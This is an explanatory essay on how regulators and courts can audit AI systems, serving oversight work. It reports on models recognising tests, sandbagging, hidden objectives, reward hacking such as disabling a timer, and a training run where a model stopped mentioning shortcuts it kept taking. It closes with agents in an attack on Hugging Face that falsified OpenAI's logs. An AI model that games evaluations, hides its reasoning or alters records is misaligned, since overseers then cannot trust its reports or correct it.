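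The clinics' program shows how a second measure helps. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 messages are urgent. To meet the 95% target, the company makes the program so sensitive that it flags 600 messages, including 49 of the urgent ones. It now catches 98% of urgent messages, but 551 of its flags are false alarms, and the nurses have little reason to look at flagged messages first. A second measure that limits false alarms would expose this. The company could then meet both targets only by making the program better at telling urgent messages from the rest, or by finding a weakness that the two measures share.

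Gasser and colleagues also describe how better measurement corrected a measurement failure. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that detected an official emissions test and reduced the car's emissions until the test ended. Researchers discovered the discrepancy by driving the cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board. The official test had become useless, but emissions could still be measured in conditions that the software didn't recognise as a test.

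For AI, the equivalent is monitoring systems after release, which is the weakest part of current practice. Gasser and colleagues cite a March 2026 NIST report which found that companies and governments put far more effort into testing systems before release than into monitoring them in use. It also found that people who do monitor them lack validated methods and a shared vocabulary. A regulator who never collects results from real clinics cannot tell when a benchmark has stopped predicting those results.

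Frequently replacing benchmarks creates a legal problem. A company is entitled to know what standard applied when it acted, and it would be unfair to punish it in 2027 for failing a test that did not exist in 2026. Regulators can deal with this by publishing the quantity they will measure and the limit they will enforce, while keeping the test items secret and changing them regularly. They should also keep old items and results after a benchmark expires, because a prosecutor may need them years later to show what a company's score meant when the company advertised it.

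## How much access does an outsider need?

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued in 2024 that outsiders with only black-box access cannot examine an AI system rigorously. Companies resist giving more access. In 2021, while lobbying the European Union over the draft AI Act, Google said there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than reading its source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

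An AI system accepts far more inputs than anyone can try. Black-box testers have to guess which ones matter, and they tend to miss rare failures such as backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave). These testers also can't test the parts of a product separately. If a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a poison, the refusal may come from the model or from a filter that the company could later remove. A developer who knows the test can also correct the outputs it covers without fixing the faulty reasoning that produced them.

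A tester with white-box access can calculate which change to an input would make a forbidden answer most likely, instead of searching by trial and error. The tester can also train the model further to find out whether it has abilities it doesn't normally show.

This is a persuasive argument that more access allows more kinds of tests. It does not show how much each test improves a particular check, or whether an official without access to a model's internals could learn the same thing from more queries. A judge choosing between full disclosure and a supervised test needs to know both.

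### An experiment on access, data and compute

Goyal and colleagues published experiments on this question in November 2026. They chose an audit task whose right answers they already knew. To stand in for the auditor, they trained a small neural network, called a probe, on examples labelled with those answers. They then scored the probe on examples that were not in its training data.

They repeat this with different amounts of access, data and compute. At first the probe gets only the model's output. It then also gets the raw score or word probabilities behind that output, followed by the activations of the hidden layers, which are the stages of calculation between a neural network's input and output. It gets the activations nearest the output first and works back towards the input. Data means the number of queries or transcripts, and compute means the size of the probe.

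For each combination of resources, the researchers record the best score from the probe designs they tried. They then draw lines through the combinations that score equally well, like contour lines on a map. If one line connects many queries and no access to the model's internals with few queries and some access, an auditor can make up for the missing access by running more queries, without losing accuracy.

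They score the probes in two ways. When the probe estimates a quantity, they use the mean absolute error (MAE), the average distance between its estimates and the true values:

MAE = (|estimate₁ − truth₁| + … + |estimateₙ − truthₙ|) ÷ n.

If the true values are 0.10 and 0.20 and the probe estimates 0.13 and 0.15, the errors are 0.03 and 0.05, and the MAE is 0.04.

When the probe sorts cases into two kinds, such as lies and honest replies, the measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen lie a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest reply. A probe that guesses at random has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUROC of 1.

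### Unequal selection rates

The first task was to estimate how much more often a program selects people from one group than from another. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers, programs that answer yes or no, on invented data with five facts about each person. They deliberately made the gap between the groups vary widely across the classifiers. The probe received 4 to 100 queries, half from each group, along with the classifier's answers, and estimated the gap.

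More queries reduced the mean absolute error (MAE) of the estimate by 4 to 10 percentage points when the probe was reasonably large, and a larger probe reduced it by 2 to 10 points. Seeing inside the classifier reduced it by only 1 to 3 points. This makes sense because the gap is a difference between two averages of the classifier's outputs, so it can be estimated from the outputs alone.

With enough queries, an auditor doesn't need a probe. Someone who submits 10,000 randomly chosen applications, half from each group, and counts the acceptances will know the gap between the groups' acceptance rates to within about two percentage points.

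But Goyal and colleagues drew their test queries from a population they had invented. Real cases are harder because the gap at an employer depends on who applies there. The job applicants suing Workday would therefore gain more from running the software on a large anonymised sample of real applications than from seeing its weights.

### Swapped answers

An official who sends test cases to a company and gets results back has to trust that the results came from those cases. If a lender's program would refuse a test applicant, for example, the lender could test a similar applicant whom the program accepts and report that result instead.

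Goyal and colleagues simulated this with 1,500 small classifiers. The probe received a query and the reported answer, and had to judge whether the answer came from a different input. When it saw only a yes-or-no answer, its AUROC stayed at about 0.50, which is no better than chance, because a bare "yes" doesn't show which applicant's data produced it. Using more queries or a larger probe didn't help.

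On average, the raw score behind the answer added 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06, the middle layer added almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input added 0.05. Those gains bring the average to only about 0.69, but this average includes probes trained on a single query per classifier. More queries helped up to about 100 per classifier, and a larger probe rarely helped.

Goyal and colleagues made the swap hard to detect by choosing the most similar input that got the opposite answer with about the same confidence. When they ignored confidence and took the nearest input with the opposite answer, the raw score was enough to detect the swap almost perfectly, because the replacements were borderline cases with scores close to zero. Grey-box access may therefore catch only a careless cheat.

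The simulated company swapped the input but passed on the activations the model really produced for the replacement. A company willing to swap answers might also invent activations, which Goyal and colleagues expect to be harder but did not test. An auditor with the weights avoids the problem by running the original input and comparing the answers.

### Lies by language models

For the third task, Goyal and colleagues used four language models with public weights (Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen), ranging from 24 to 72 billion parameters. The transcripts came from an existing collection, Liars' Bench. In each one, a user asks the model whether a simple statement is true, such as "Bishkek is a name of a city". In some transcripts, the model had instructions to deceive the user. A reply counted as a lie if the model had such instructions and wrongly answered a question it otherwise got right.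 The probe received the question and the reply, but not the instructions.

The table gives the average AUROC across the four models for the largest probe.

| What the probe received | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the question and reply | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Also a summary of the word probabilities | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Also one hidden layer near the output | 0.92 | 0.98 |
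| Also five deeper hidden layers | 0.94 | 0.99 |

A probe given one of the model's hidden layers and 100 transcripts scored 0.92, slightly better than the 0.90 scored by a probe given 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers. The best results required both a hidden layer and the larger set of transcripts. Deeper layers added very little, so a company that showed an auditor one layer would have disclosed most of what was useful for this task. Making the probe 25 times larger raised the score by at most 0.035.

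The averages hide differences between the models. With 3,000 transcripts and text alone, a smaller probe scored 0.91 on Gemma but only 0.78 on Mistral. For Mistral, 3,000 transcripts without hidden layers worked better than 100 transcripts with one hidden layer. A regulator who set an access rule after testing only Gemma could ask Mistral's developer for too little.

Even a lie detector with an AUROC of 0.98 can produce many false accusations when lies are rare. It might catch 93% of lies and wrongly flag 7% of honest replies. If 100 of 10,000 replies are lies, it would catch 93 of them and flag 693 honest replies, so only about one flag in eight would be correct. An investigator could use the flags to decide which replies to read, but not to count the lies.

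Goyal and colleagues got their most important result by testing the probes on three kinds of lie that were not in the training data. In the first, a user announces a harmful plan and asks whether the model knows the answer to a dangerous question, and the model falsely denies knowing it. In the second, the model deliberately picks a wrong option. In the third, it falsely describes its own character. With all the data and access, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 on the familiar lies to 0.67 on the new ones. On the deliberately wrong options, the probes for Llama and Mistral scored 0.49 and 0.47, no better than guessing.

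More transcripts or greater access sometimes lowered scores. For probes that used hidden layers, going from 100 to 3,000 transcripts lowered the average score on unfamiliar lies by 0.015 to 0.028. For Llama's deliberately wrong options, the score fell from 0.57 with word probabilities to 0.49 with every hidden layer.

Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes partly learned to detect the effects of an instruction to deceive. If so, this is a failure of construct validity, because the test measured obedience to an instruction as well as lying. An expert who uses such a detector in court should expect the other side to ask what kinds of lie it was trained on. Even with access to a model's internals, the expert still needs to validate the test on the behaviour at issue.

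These experiments have other limits. The classifiers in the first two tasks were tiny compared with commercial products. For those tasks, the paper's contour charts show the best of 64 runs at each setting, and an auditor with one attempt can't count on matching it. Training a probe also requires examples with known answers, which an investigator may not have. But a better method might get more from the same access, so a low score does not prove a check is impossible. The experiments also did not vary access to weights, training data or internal documents.

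### Searching for a hidden objective

In 2025 Marks and colleagues tested a harder kind of audit, in which the auditors did not know what they were looking for. One group trained a language model to exploit known flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, and to conceal that objective. Four other teams then searched for the objective, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

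The team that failed could only query the model and had neither the weights nor the training data, so its failure doesn't show which of the two mattered more. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that the successful teams relied heavily on samples of the training data. An investigator with limited bargaining power might therefore do better to ask for those samples than for the weights, though a game with one model and four teams is weak evidence.

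A human team can't fairly test itself on the same model twice, because it already knows the answer the second time. Sheshadri and colleagues instead used an AI agent, which they could run many times. They built 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, and trained the models not to reveal them. The agent questioned each model, then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and succeeded if any guess was right.

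The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat and 58.0% with the best tool, a black-box tool in which a second AI model wrote many varied openings for the target model to continue. White-box tools, which inspect the target model's internals, helped on the easier models but never matched the best black-box tools. On the models most strongly trained not to confess, the agent did slightly worse on average with white-box tools than with chat alone.

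Part of the trouble was that the agent could not interpret what it found. For example, one model faked solutions to impossible programming problems by writing in the answers the tests expected. A white-box tool pointed to programming competitions, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating.

This result weakens the assumption that more access always helps, but it doesn't refute Casper and colleagues. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and human specialists might use the internals better. The agent also lacked the training data, which seems to have helped most in the earlier game. The "black-box" tools required more access than an ordinary customer usually gets, since many commercial services don't let users make the model continue raw text or begin its reply with chosen words.

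Auditors may also want to know whether a model is hiding an ability. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which a team audited five models. Two did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, and three were harmless but had odd habits meant to cause false alarms. After 160 person-hours on transcripts, prompts and the models' internals, the team judged only one model correctly. It flagged all three harmless models and missed one of the two that were hiding an ability. After another 80 hours, in which it could also train the models, it judged two correctly.

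In that second period, however, the team found that training on a single correct example of the task restored the full ability of every model that had been underperforming. The training sometimes improved the harmless models too, so it could not reliably show which models had been underperforming. A regulator who only wants to know what a model can do doesn't need to make that distinction, and could test every model after such training. These models underperformed because people had trained them to, and it might be harder to restore the full ability of a model that underperformed strategically without being trained to do so.

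### Is this the model that was tested?

An evaluation is useful to customers only if they get the model that the evaluators tested. A company that runs a model for others can save money by storing the model's weights less precisely, which may change its answers, or by substituting a cheaper model, and customers see the same name in either case.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a check that needs only black-box access to the service. The tester sends the same prompts many times to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, called the reference. Even the same model's answers vary from run to run, so the tester compares the two sets of answers as a whole.

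For each pair of answers to the same prompt, the tester counts the positions at which they have the same word, word fragment or character. The test then calculates

D = R + S − 2M,

where R is the average number of matches between two reference answers, S is the average between two answers from the service, and M is the average between one of each. Suppose reference answers match one another at 20 positions on average, and so do the service's answers. If both come from the same model, mixed pairs should also match at about 20, and D will be near zero. If mixed pairs match at only 12, D is 20 + 20 − 24 = 16.

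To find out how large D gets by chance, the tester draws pairs of collections from the reference model alone and calculates D for each pair. A service fails if its D is larger than 95% of those values, which sets the false alarm rate at 5%.

With 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% across several kinds of alteration. It detected the mildest reduction in precision much less often. It detected about three in four swaps between models in the Llama family, and all other swaps for a different model.

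Gao and colleagues then tested 31 services through which nine companies were selling access to Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. They used a stricter threshold, with a false-alarm rate of 1%, and 11 services failed. Each audit cost less than $1. Some failures were as large as the difference between two unrelated models. A failure doesn't prove dishonesty, because a faulty setting can also change the answers. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the companies tested, and all of its services passed. The researchers say they did not share the work with any of the companies before publishing it.

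Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, measured the test's errors on six services they had built themselves, three honest and three with a substituted model. It wrongly flagged the honest services 4.67% of the time and missed substitutions 18.67% of the time. In a second method, called fingerprinting, the tester sends the service chosen questions and finds which known model's answers are closest to the service's. It had lower error rates, 3% and 5%.

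A regulator who ran the statistical test on an honest company every week would get two or three false alarms a year. If the results of two tests are independent, requiring two failures in a row would cut the false-alarm rate to about 0.2%, but would catch only about two-thirds of substitutions.

Zhang and colleagues also examined three unofficial resellers that offer popular models to customers who can't easily buy them directly. Of 24 services, 11 failed the fingerprint test. A service that passed could still perform poorly. On medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% through Google's own service but only about 37% through each of the resellers, even though all three passed the fingerprint test for that model. The cause is unknown. An investigator should therefore test a model's performance on the relevant tasks as well as its identity.

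Anyone can download Llama to use as a reference. If a model's owner keeps the weights private, an evaluator could instead save several hundred answers and the exact settings on the day of the evaluation, and keep the prompts secret. An investigator could later send the same prompts to the public service and compare its answers with the saved ones. A mismatch would show that the service had changed, possibly through an ordinary update, and the company would have to explain why the old evaluation still applies.

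### Matching the access to the claim

Refuting a claim often takes less access than confirming it. For example, a single conversation that reveals a model's secret loyalty disproves the claim that it has none, and an official can have that conversation through an ordinary account. The table gives the least access needed to test each claim seriously, whether the claim passes or fails. "Experiment" means that researchers have compared levels of access or measured how well the check works, and "argument" means that the entry follows from the claim itself or from how the technique works.

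| Claim | Least access that can test it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The program selects two groups at nearly equal rates | Black-box, with many queries and a realistic sample of applicants | Experiment on small classifiers (Goyal and colleagues); argument for the realistic sample |
| The product is 98% accurate | Black-box, with new test items and a sound answer key | Argument |
| Customers get the model that evaluators tested | Black-box, with saved answers or a trusted copy | Experiment (Gao and colleagues; Zhang and colleagues); the test misses about one substitution in five |
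| The results a company sent belong to the inputs it received | Raw scores for a careless swap; hidden layers or the ability to run the model for a careful one | Experiment on small classifiers (Goyal and colleagues); argument for running the model |
| The model does not lie in a particular, known way | One hidden layer, with labelled examples of that kind of lie | Experiment on four language models (Goyal and colleagues) |
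| The model does not lie in any way | No level known to be enough | Experiment; detectors did much worse on unfamiliar lies |
| The model has no hidden objective | No level known to be enough; samples of training data seem to help most | Experiment, with mixed results on the value of internals (Sheshadri and colleagues) |
| The model lacks a dangerous ability | Permission to train the model on correct examples | Experiment on a few models (Taylor and colleagues) |
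| The safeguards withstand a determined attacker | White-box, so that testers can calculate the strongest attacks | Argument, supported by earlier research on attacks (Casper and colleagues) |
| The developer did not train the model on certain data | The training data and the records of how the developer collected it | Argument |
| The company knew of no serious failures | Internal test results, incident logs and messages; access to the model is not enough | Argument |

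## What if the company or the model distorts the measurement?

The usual sample-size calculations assume that errors are random. But someone who wants the system to pass may push every result in the same direction, and a larger sample then only makes the wrong result more precise. A checker therefore has to ask who gains from a good score and what they could have influenced, even without reason to suspect fraud.

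A company can distort a measurement by choosing which results to report or by preparing its system for the test. An AI model can distort it by behaving differently when it recognises a test, or by finding a way to score well without doing the task. The numbers may look the same in either case, but the company's staff may not know what the model did, and if they didn't, there is no lie to prosecute as fraud.

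### Volkswagen's diesel engines

Volkswagen and its Audi and Porsche brands sold about 590,000 diesel cars in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016, with software that cut emissions only during official tests, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, a group of harmful pollutants. The software recognised a test from the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure, according to the agency's violation notice, quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*.

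The researchers who exposed the gap were trying to show that low diesel emissions were feasible, not to find fraud. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, knew that diesel cars in Europe emitted more on the road than in official tests. It wanted to use diesel cars sold in America as evidence for European lawmakers. West Virginia University proposed a study costing about $194,000 and received about $69,000.

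For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) drove three cars over five Californian routes with portable emissions-measuring equipment on board. Two of the cars also went through the official test on rollers at the state regulator's laboratory. The report called the three cars Vehicles A, B and C. Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016) later gave the models in *The VW Story and Its Impact on Future In-use Emissions Compliance*.

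| Car | Nitrogen oxides in the official test (limit 0.044 g/km) | Nitrogen oxides on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | 0.022 g/km | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| Volkswagen Passat | 0.016 g/km | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| BMW | No result | At or below the limit, except about 10 times the limit on a hilly route |

On the road, the Jetta emitted 30 to 70 times as much as it had in the laboratory.

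The comparison was convincing because the same cars were used in both tests. With road results alone, Volkswagen could have blamed the portable equipment, but the team had checked that equipment against the laboratory's on the Passat. Driving conditions didn't explain the gap either. The engines were already warm, which should have kept emissions low. The Jetta emitted 19% to 90% more while its soot filter was cleaning itself, but that is too small an increase to explain the gap. The BMW met the limit on most routes, so a diesel car could meet it in ordinary traffic.

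The researchers also did not need Volkswagen's cooperation, because they could measure the cars' emissions without reading the software.

The researchers were also lucky. CAFEE (2019), the university's engine research centre, wrote that "serendipity played a major role". They had planned to work in West Virginia and northern Florida, but moved to southern California because they could find suitable cars there. They then added the state laboratory to the study, which gave them official results to compare with.

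The study covered three cars, and Thompson and colleagues warned against generalising from them. It did not prove that anybody had cheated, but the EPA later said the study had raised questions about Volkswagen's emissions, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015). The final report came out in May 2014, but Volkswagen's engineers did not admit to California's regulator that they had used a "defeat device" until September 2015, after a voluntary recall. In January 2017 the company agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion. An outside measurement can start a case like this, but it took a regulator with the power to keep questioning Volkswagen to get the explanation.

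American regulators had some warning. Carder and colleagues report that the EPA sued Volkswagen over defeat devices on four of its 1973 models and the company settled for $120,000.

### Publishing the best score

A company can also mislead with scores from genuine tests by publishing only the good ones. Chatbot Arena is a public website that shows visitors answers from two AI models, asks which they prefer and turns the votes into a ranking. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that the site let a small group of companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon were among the main beneficiaries in the period the paper covered.

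In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. On the site's chess-style scale, a 100-point lead means that visitors should prefer the higher-ranked model about 64% of the time. Some of that gain could be real, because the best of ten different versions may be better than the average one. To see how much luck could contribute, the researchers submitted several variants to the real site and found that this gave an advantage even when the underlying models were identical. The ranking's statistical method assumes an unbiased sample of results, and a company that withdraws its low scores breaks that assumption.

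The same problem arises with an ordinary accuracy test. Suppose the clinics' message-flagging program truly flags 94% of urgent messages, and the company tests it on 100 new ones. The chance that it flags at least 98 of them is about 5.7%. If the company runs ten such tests, the chance that at least one of them reaches 98 is

1 − (1 − 0.057)^10 ≈ 0.44.

A company that runs ten tests and publishes the best therefore has almost an even chance of being able to advertise 98%, with a real test on file to support it. An investigator who asks for "the test behind the claim" will receive that test and find nothing wrong with it. It is better to ask for every test of the program, with dates, including the ones that staff abandoned.

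Trying many versions and keeping the best is normal engineering, and Chatbot Arena's policy allowed it, so it is not evidence of fraud by itself. An honest company can choose the best version on one set of items, test that version on a fresh set, and publish the second score, which is not inflated by the luck that helped the version win the first time.

### Test questions in the training data

Data contamination is often accidental, because developers collect training text from the internet, where many benchmarks are public. Gasser and colleagues note that it affected Meta's Llama 2 as well as GPT-4, and that such contamination made it hard to tell how much of a later improvement in scores was real.

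An investigator can estimate how much a leak could have mattered. Let a be the system's accuracy on new questions and c the share of test questions that leaked. If the system answers every leaked question correctly, its score s will be

s = c + (1 − c) × a.

Suppose the clinics' program flags 81% of new urgent messages and the training files contain 30% of the test messages. If the program flags every urgent message it saw in training, its expected score is 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.81, or about 87%. For the leak alone to explain the advertised 98%, it would have had to cover nearly nine in ten of the test messages. The investigator should therefore look for a second cause, such as a narrow definition of "urgent" or selective reporting.

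The calculation needs the training data, which outsiders seldom have. Without it, they can compare the system's scores on old public questions with its scores on new ones. A large drop suggests a leak, but it could also mean that the new questions are harder. Other systems can help settle this, especially ones whose training ended before the old questions were published. If those systems score equally well on both sets, a difference in difficulty is unlikely to explain the drop.

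Gasser and colleagues list other warning signs that a benchmark is no longer useful. Scores may suddenly approach the maximum, the leading systems may become hard to tell apart, or scores may rise without any improvement in real use. The first two also happen when systems get good at the task, so results from real use are the most informative.

### Audit evidence prepared to look fair

Some audits rely on records that the company selects. Suppose a lender approved 300 of 500 men and 200 of 500 women. An auditor asks for 200 records, and the lender hands over 100 from each group, with 50 approvals in each. Every record is genuine, but the sample no longer shows the gap of 20 percentage points. The auditor can prevent this by drawing the records at random from a complete list, and can test whether the list is complete by comparing it with an independent total, such as the number of loans in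 the lender's audited accounts.

It is better for the auditor to send in test applications, but the lender can still distort the answers. Goyal and colleagues call this "fair-washing" and simulated one form of it by substituting answers. They conclude from earlier research that auditors should test whether the evidence they receive is faithful.

An auditor who sees only the answers can't detect the deception if the company recognises the audit and answers as an honest company would. Suppose one lender treats men and women equally, while another discriminates against its customers but recognises the auditor's applications and answers them exactly as the fair lender would. The auditor gets identical answers from both, so any method of judging those answers is as likely to wrongly accuse the fair lender as to catch the dishonest one, however many applications the auditor sends. For the same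 reason, California's laboratory could have repeated the official test on the Jetta a thousand times without finding the problem.

The argument fails if the lender can't tell the auditor's applications from real ones. It also fails if the auditor can find out what real customers were told. The auditor could then submit real customers' applications again and compare the answers. If the two answers differ in a share d of all cases, the chance of finding at least one difference among n randomly chosen cases is

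1 − (1 − d)^n.

With d at 5%, 60 cases give a chance of about 95%. This works only if the program always gives the same answer to the same application and has not changed in the meantime. Matching answers would show only that the auditor had tested the program customers get, and that program might still be unfair. Gasser and colleagues suggest that a regulator overseeing credit scores should check whether the model has come to rely on proxies, such as postcodes or shopping habits, that get around fairness audits.

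### Models that recognise a test

An AI model may learn to recognise a test without anyone intending it, whereas Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to do this. Gasser and colleagues say there is now direct evidence that the most capable models can detect that someone is evaluating them and why.

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes how this awareness grew in one model during reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful answers and was used here to improve the model's abilities. As training went on, the model wrote more often in its reasoning that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend, and it often identified these tests correctly.

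Whether a scenario was real, or whether someone was testing the model's alignment, was not especially prominent in the model's reasoning, although the researchers first thought it was trying to work this out. In their simplified environment, the model increasingly favoured hints about what would earn a reward over direct instructions as training went on. If other models do the same, testers may have to hide what they are scoring as well as make tests more realistic.

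Recognising a test does not necessarily change a score. A model that knows it is taking a mathematics test may solve exactly the same problems. The concern is with tests of behaviour, where the model could act well only when it thinks someone is checking. Suppose it misbehaves in 2% of ordinary tasks but never in a test it recognises, and it recognises three-quarters of the tests. The measured rate will be

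0.25 × 2% = 0.5%,

a quarter of the true one. A checker who knew the share of recognised tests could correct for it, but counting the times a model mentions a test gives only a minimum, since it may recognise others without saying so. A more direct check is to give the model the same task with and without signs of a test and compare what it does. That measures the effect of the signs the testers thought to remove.

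A model could make itself look safer by deliberately doing badly on a test for dangerous abilities. In its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), on one of its frontier models, has a section on evaluation awareness (a model recognizing that it is being tested) and deliberate underperformance. When a developer claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability, officials should look for a section like this and ask what the developer did to rule out underperformance.

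Models also raise their scores by cheating at the task. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, found that agents "routinely attempted to cheat on our hardest evaluation tasks", as quoted in a commentary by the podcaster Robert Wiblin. On one programming task, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts when METR made the task hard enough. In another case, a model told to make a program run faster disabled the timer instead.

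Testers who miss a model's cheating will overstate its ability. Counting detected cheating as failure may understate it, because the model might have been able to solve some of those tasks without cheating. Testers should therefore report the number of cheating attempts separately and explain how they scored them.

The newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks, according to a report covered in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026). Testers may detect fewer cheats because the models cheat less or because the cheats have become harder to see. Google has published an example of the second from its own training.

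### The 61% fall in Google's training run

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and investigators can search that text for signs of cheating. Google described how this can go wrong in October 2026. Dragan and Popa (2026) reported in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that a training penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. A shortcut means satisfying the check on a task without doing the task as intended. The model could then avoid the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by writing less about them.

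*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), a series of forum posts, quotes figures from Google's longer report. Over the course of training, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while features associated with shortcuts became 26% more frequent in the solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google took these figures from a small training run that was not part of any production model, so they are not failure rates for Gemini 4 Argon.

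An investigator who had only the first figure would conclude that the penalty had worked and that the model was taking less than half as many shortcuts. A company could quote the 61% in an advertisement, and anyone who counted the words in the model's reasoning again would confirm it, but the figure measures only how much the model wrote about shortcuts.

The three percentages are hard to combine into a single account. The table below assumes that the model took 1,000 shortcuts at the start. The second column assumes that the total number of shortcuts rose by 26%, and the third assumes that the number it openly discussed fell by 61%. Both use Google's figure of 36.4% for the silent share at the end.

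| | Start | End, if all shortcuts rose by 26% | End, if openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openly discussed | 888 | 801 | 346 |
| Silent | 112 | 459 | 198 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,260 | 544 |

On one reading the model took more shortcuts, and on the other it took just over half as many. The most likely explanation is that the 61% counts terms. A model that mentions a shortcut once instead of five times uses 80% fewer terms without hiding anything. The 26% is a better guide to what the model did because it comes from the solutions. However, a suspicious feature in a solution does not prove that the model took a shortcut. Silent shortcuts increased by 77% or about fourfold, depending on the reading.

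Google also did a similar run in which the penalty was no longer based on the model's reasoning, and the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This is fairly good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them in the other run, though two training runs can't show how large the effect would be in another model.

An investigator who wants to use a model's written reasoning as evidence should first ask whether training changed that reasoning, by accident or on purpose. Some models are also unusually good at controlling what they write in their reasoning. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher on this ability than all current models, and that nobody knew this at its release because the benchmark did not yet exist.

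Google deserves credit for publishing a mistake that outsiders could hardly have found. To find it, they would have needed both the solutions and the reasoning from the beginning and end of training.

### Countermeasures and their gaps

The simplest precaution is to use test items that the company has never seen. This prevents the company from training the model on the answers or choosing the version that best suits a known set of questions. It does not stop a model from detecting that the items are a test. The items are also hard to reuse, because sending them to the company's own service reveals them to the company. A regulator that plans to test the same product every year therefore needs new items each time and some evidence that each set is as hard as the last.

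Testers can also plant shortcuts that they know how to detect. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) did this with a leading benchmark of programming and other command-line tasks. A program then counts the cheating, without relying on human inspectors or AI judges, both of which can be unreliable. The program also doesn't rely on what the model writes about itself, so a fall like the one in Google's training run would not distort the count. But the count covers only the planted shortcuts. A model might ignore those and find one that the testers did not know about, or avoid them because they look like bait.

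Unannounced tests make it harder for a company to prepare. For cars, Carder and colleagues suggested "surprise" driving cycles and cycles that regulators refresh periodically, and a week after accusing Volkswagen, the EPA announced that its compliance checks would include screening for defeat devices. A surprise date would not have been enough, because Volkswagen's software responded to the conditions of the test. An AI regulator likewise needs to vary the form of the test and, where possible, run it through an ordinary customer's account. Such an account gives only black-box access and is unavailable before a product goes on sale.

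Sampling from real use is the closest equivalent to the road test that exposed Volkswagen. The clinics' program can't behave differently for a test if every message is real, and an auditor who draws a random sample from the clinics' own records doesn't depend on the company's selection. The company can still dispute the results, because nurses have to decide afterwards which messages were urgent. Privacy rules may limit what the auditor can read, and ruling out rare failures still takes thousands of messages. Some patients may also have been harmed by the time anyone can sample real use.

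Because each of these methods can miss something, a checker should compare kinds of evidence that the same person or model could not easily distort together, such as laboratory and road tests in the Volkswagen case, or the reasoning and the solutions in Google's training run. If the two disagree, the checker knows where to investigate, though not yet which source is wrong.

Agreement between sources is reassuring only if they are independent. A company's test report, its summary for investors and its answer to a subpoena may all repeat one number from the same dashboard. Logs are not independent of the model if the model could alter them. In the attack on Hugging Face, agents falsified some of the logs. An investigator should find out who or what could write to each record and look for at least one that neither the company nor the model could change, such as the victim's own server logs.

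## What have outside evaluators been able to establish at AI companies?

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports what three outsiders learned about the attack on Hugging Face in six days at OpenAI's offices. They used OpenAI's own records, some of which the agents had falsified. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt, from the research group Redwood Research, worked under contract to METR. Their report is a good test of what outsiders can establish, because OpenAI showed them a great deal and they describe carefully what they could not see.

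### Seven questions and a set of dates

On 29 July 2026 OpenAI and the researchers agreed on seven questions. The researchers would ask which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, how they worked together, and whether the benchmark they were working on had contributed. OpenAI asked for the last question. The other six resemble ones METR had already proposed for similar investigations.

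OpenAI set the dates the agreement covered, from 26 June, when it said a model first gained administrator access to its shared software store, to 13 July, when it said the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place. These dates suit a history of the attack, but they leave out relevant events before and after it. OpenAI has said publicly that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and that they continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The agreement also excluded the company's safeguards, its own investigation and repair plans, and how training had produced the behaviour.

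OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. The researchers' private report to the company included more than 100 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public report. It also removed some details of how it had trained and used the main model. Wijk and colleagues state that, apart from redactions they point out in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

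### What the agents did

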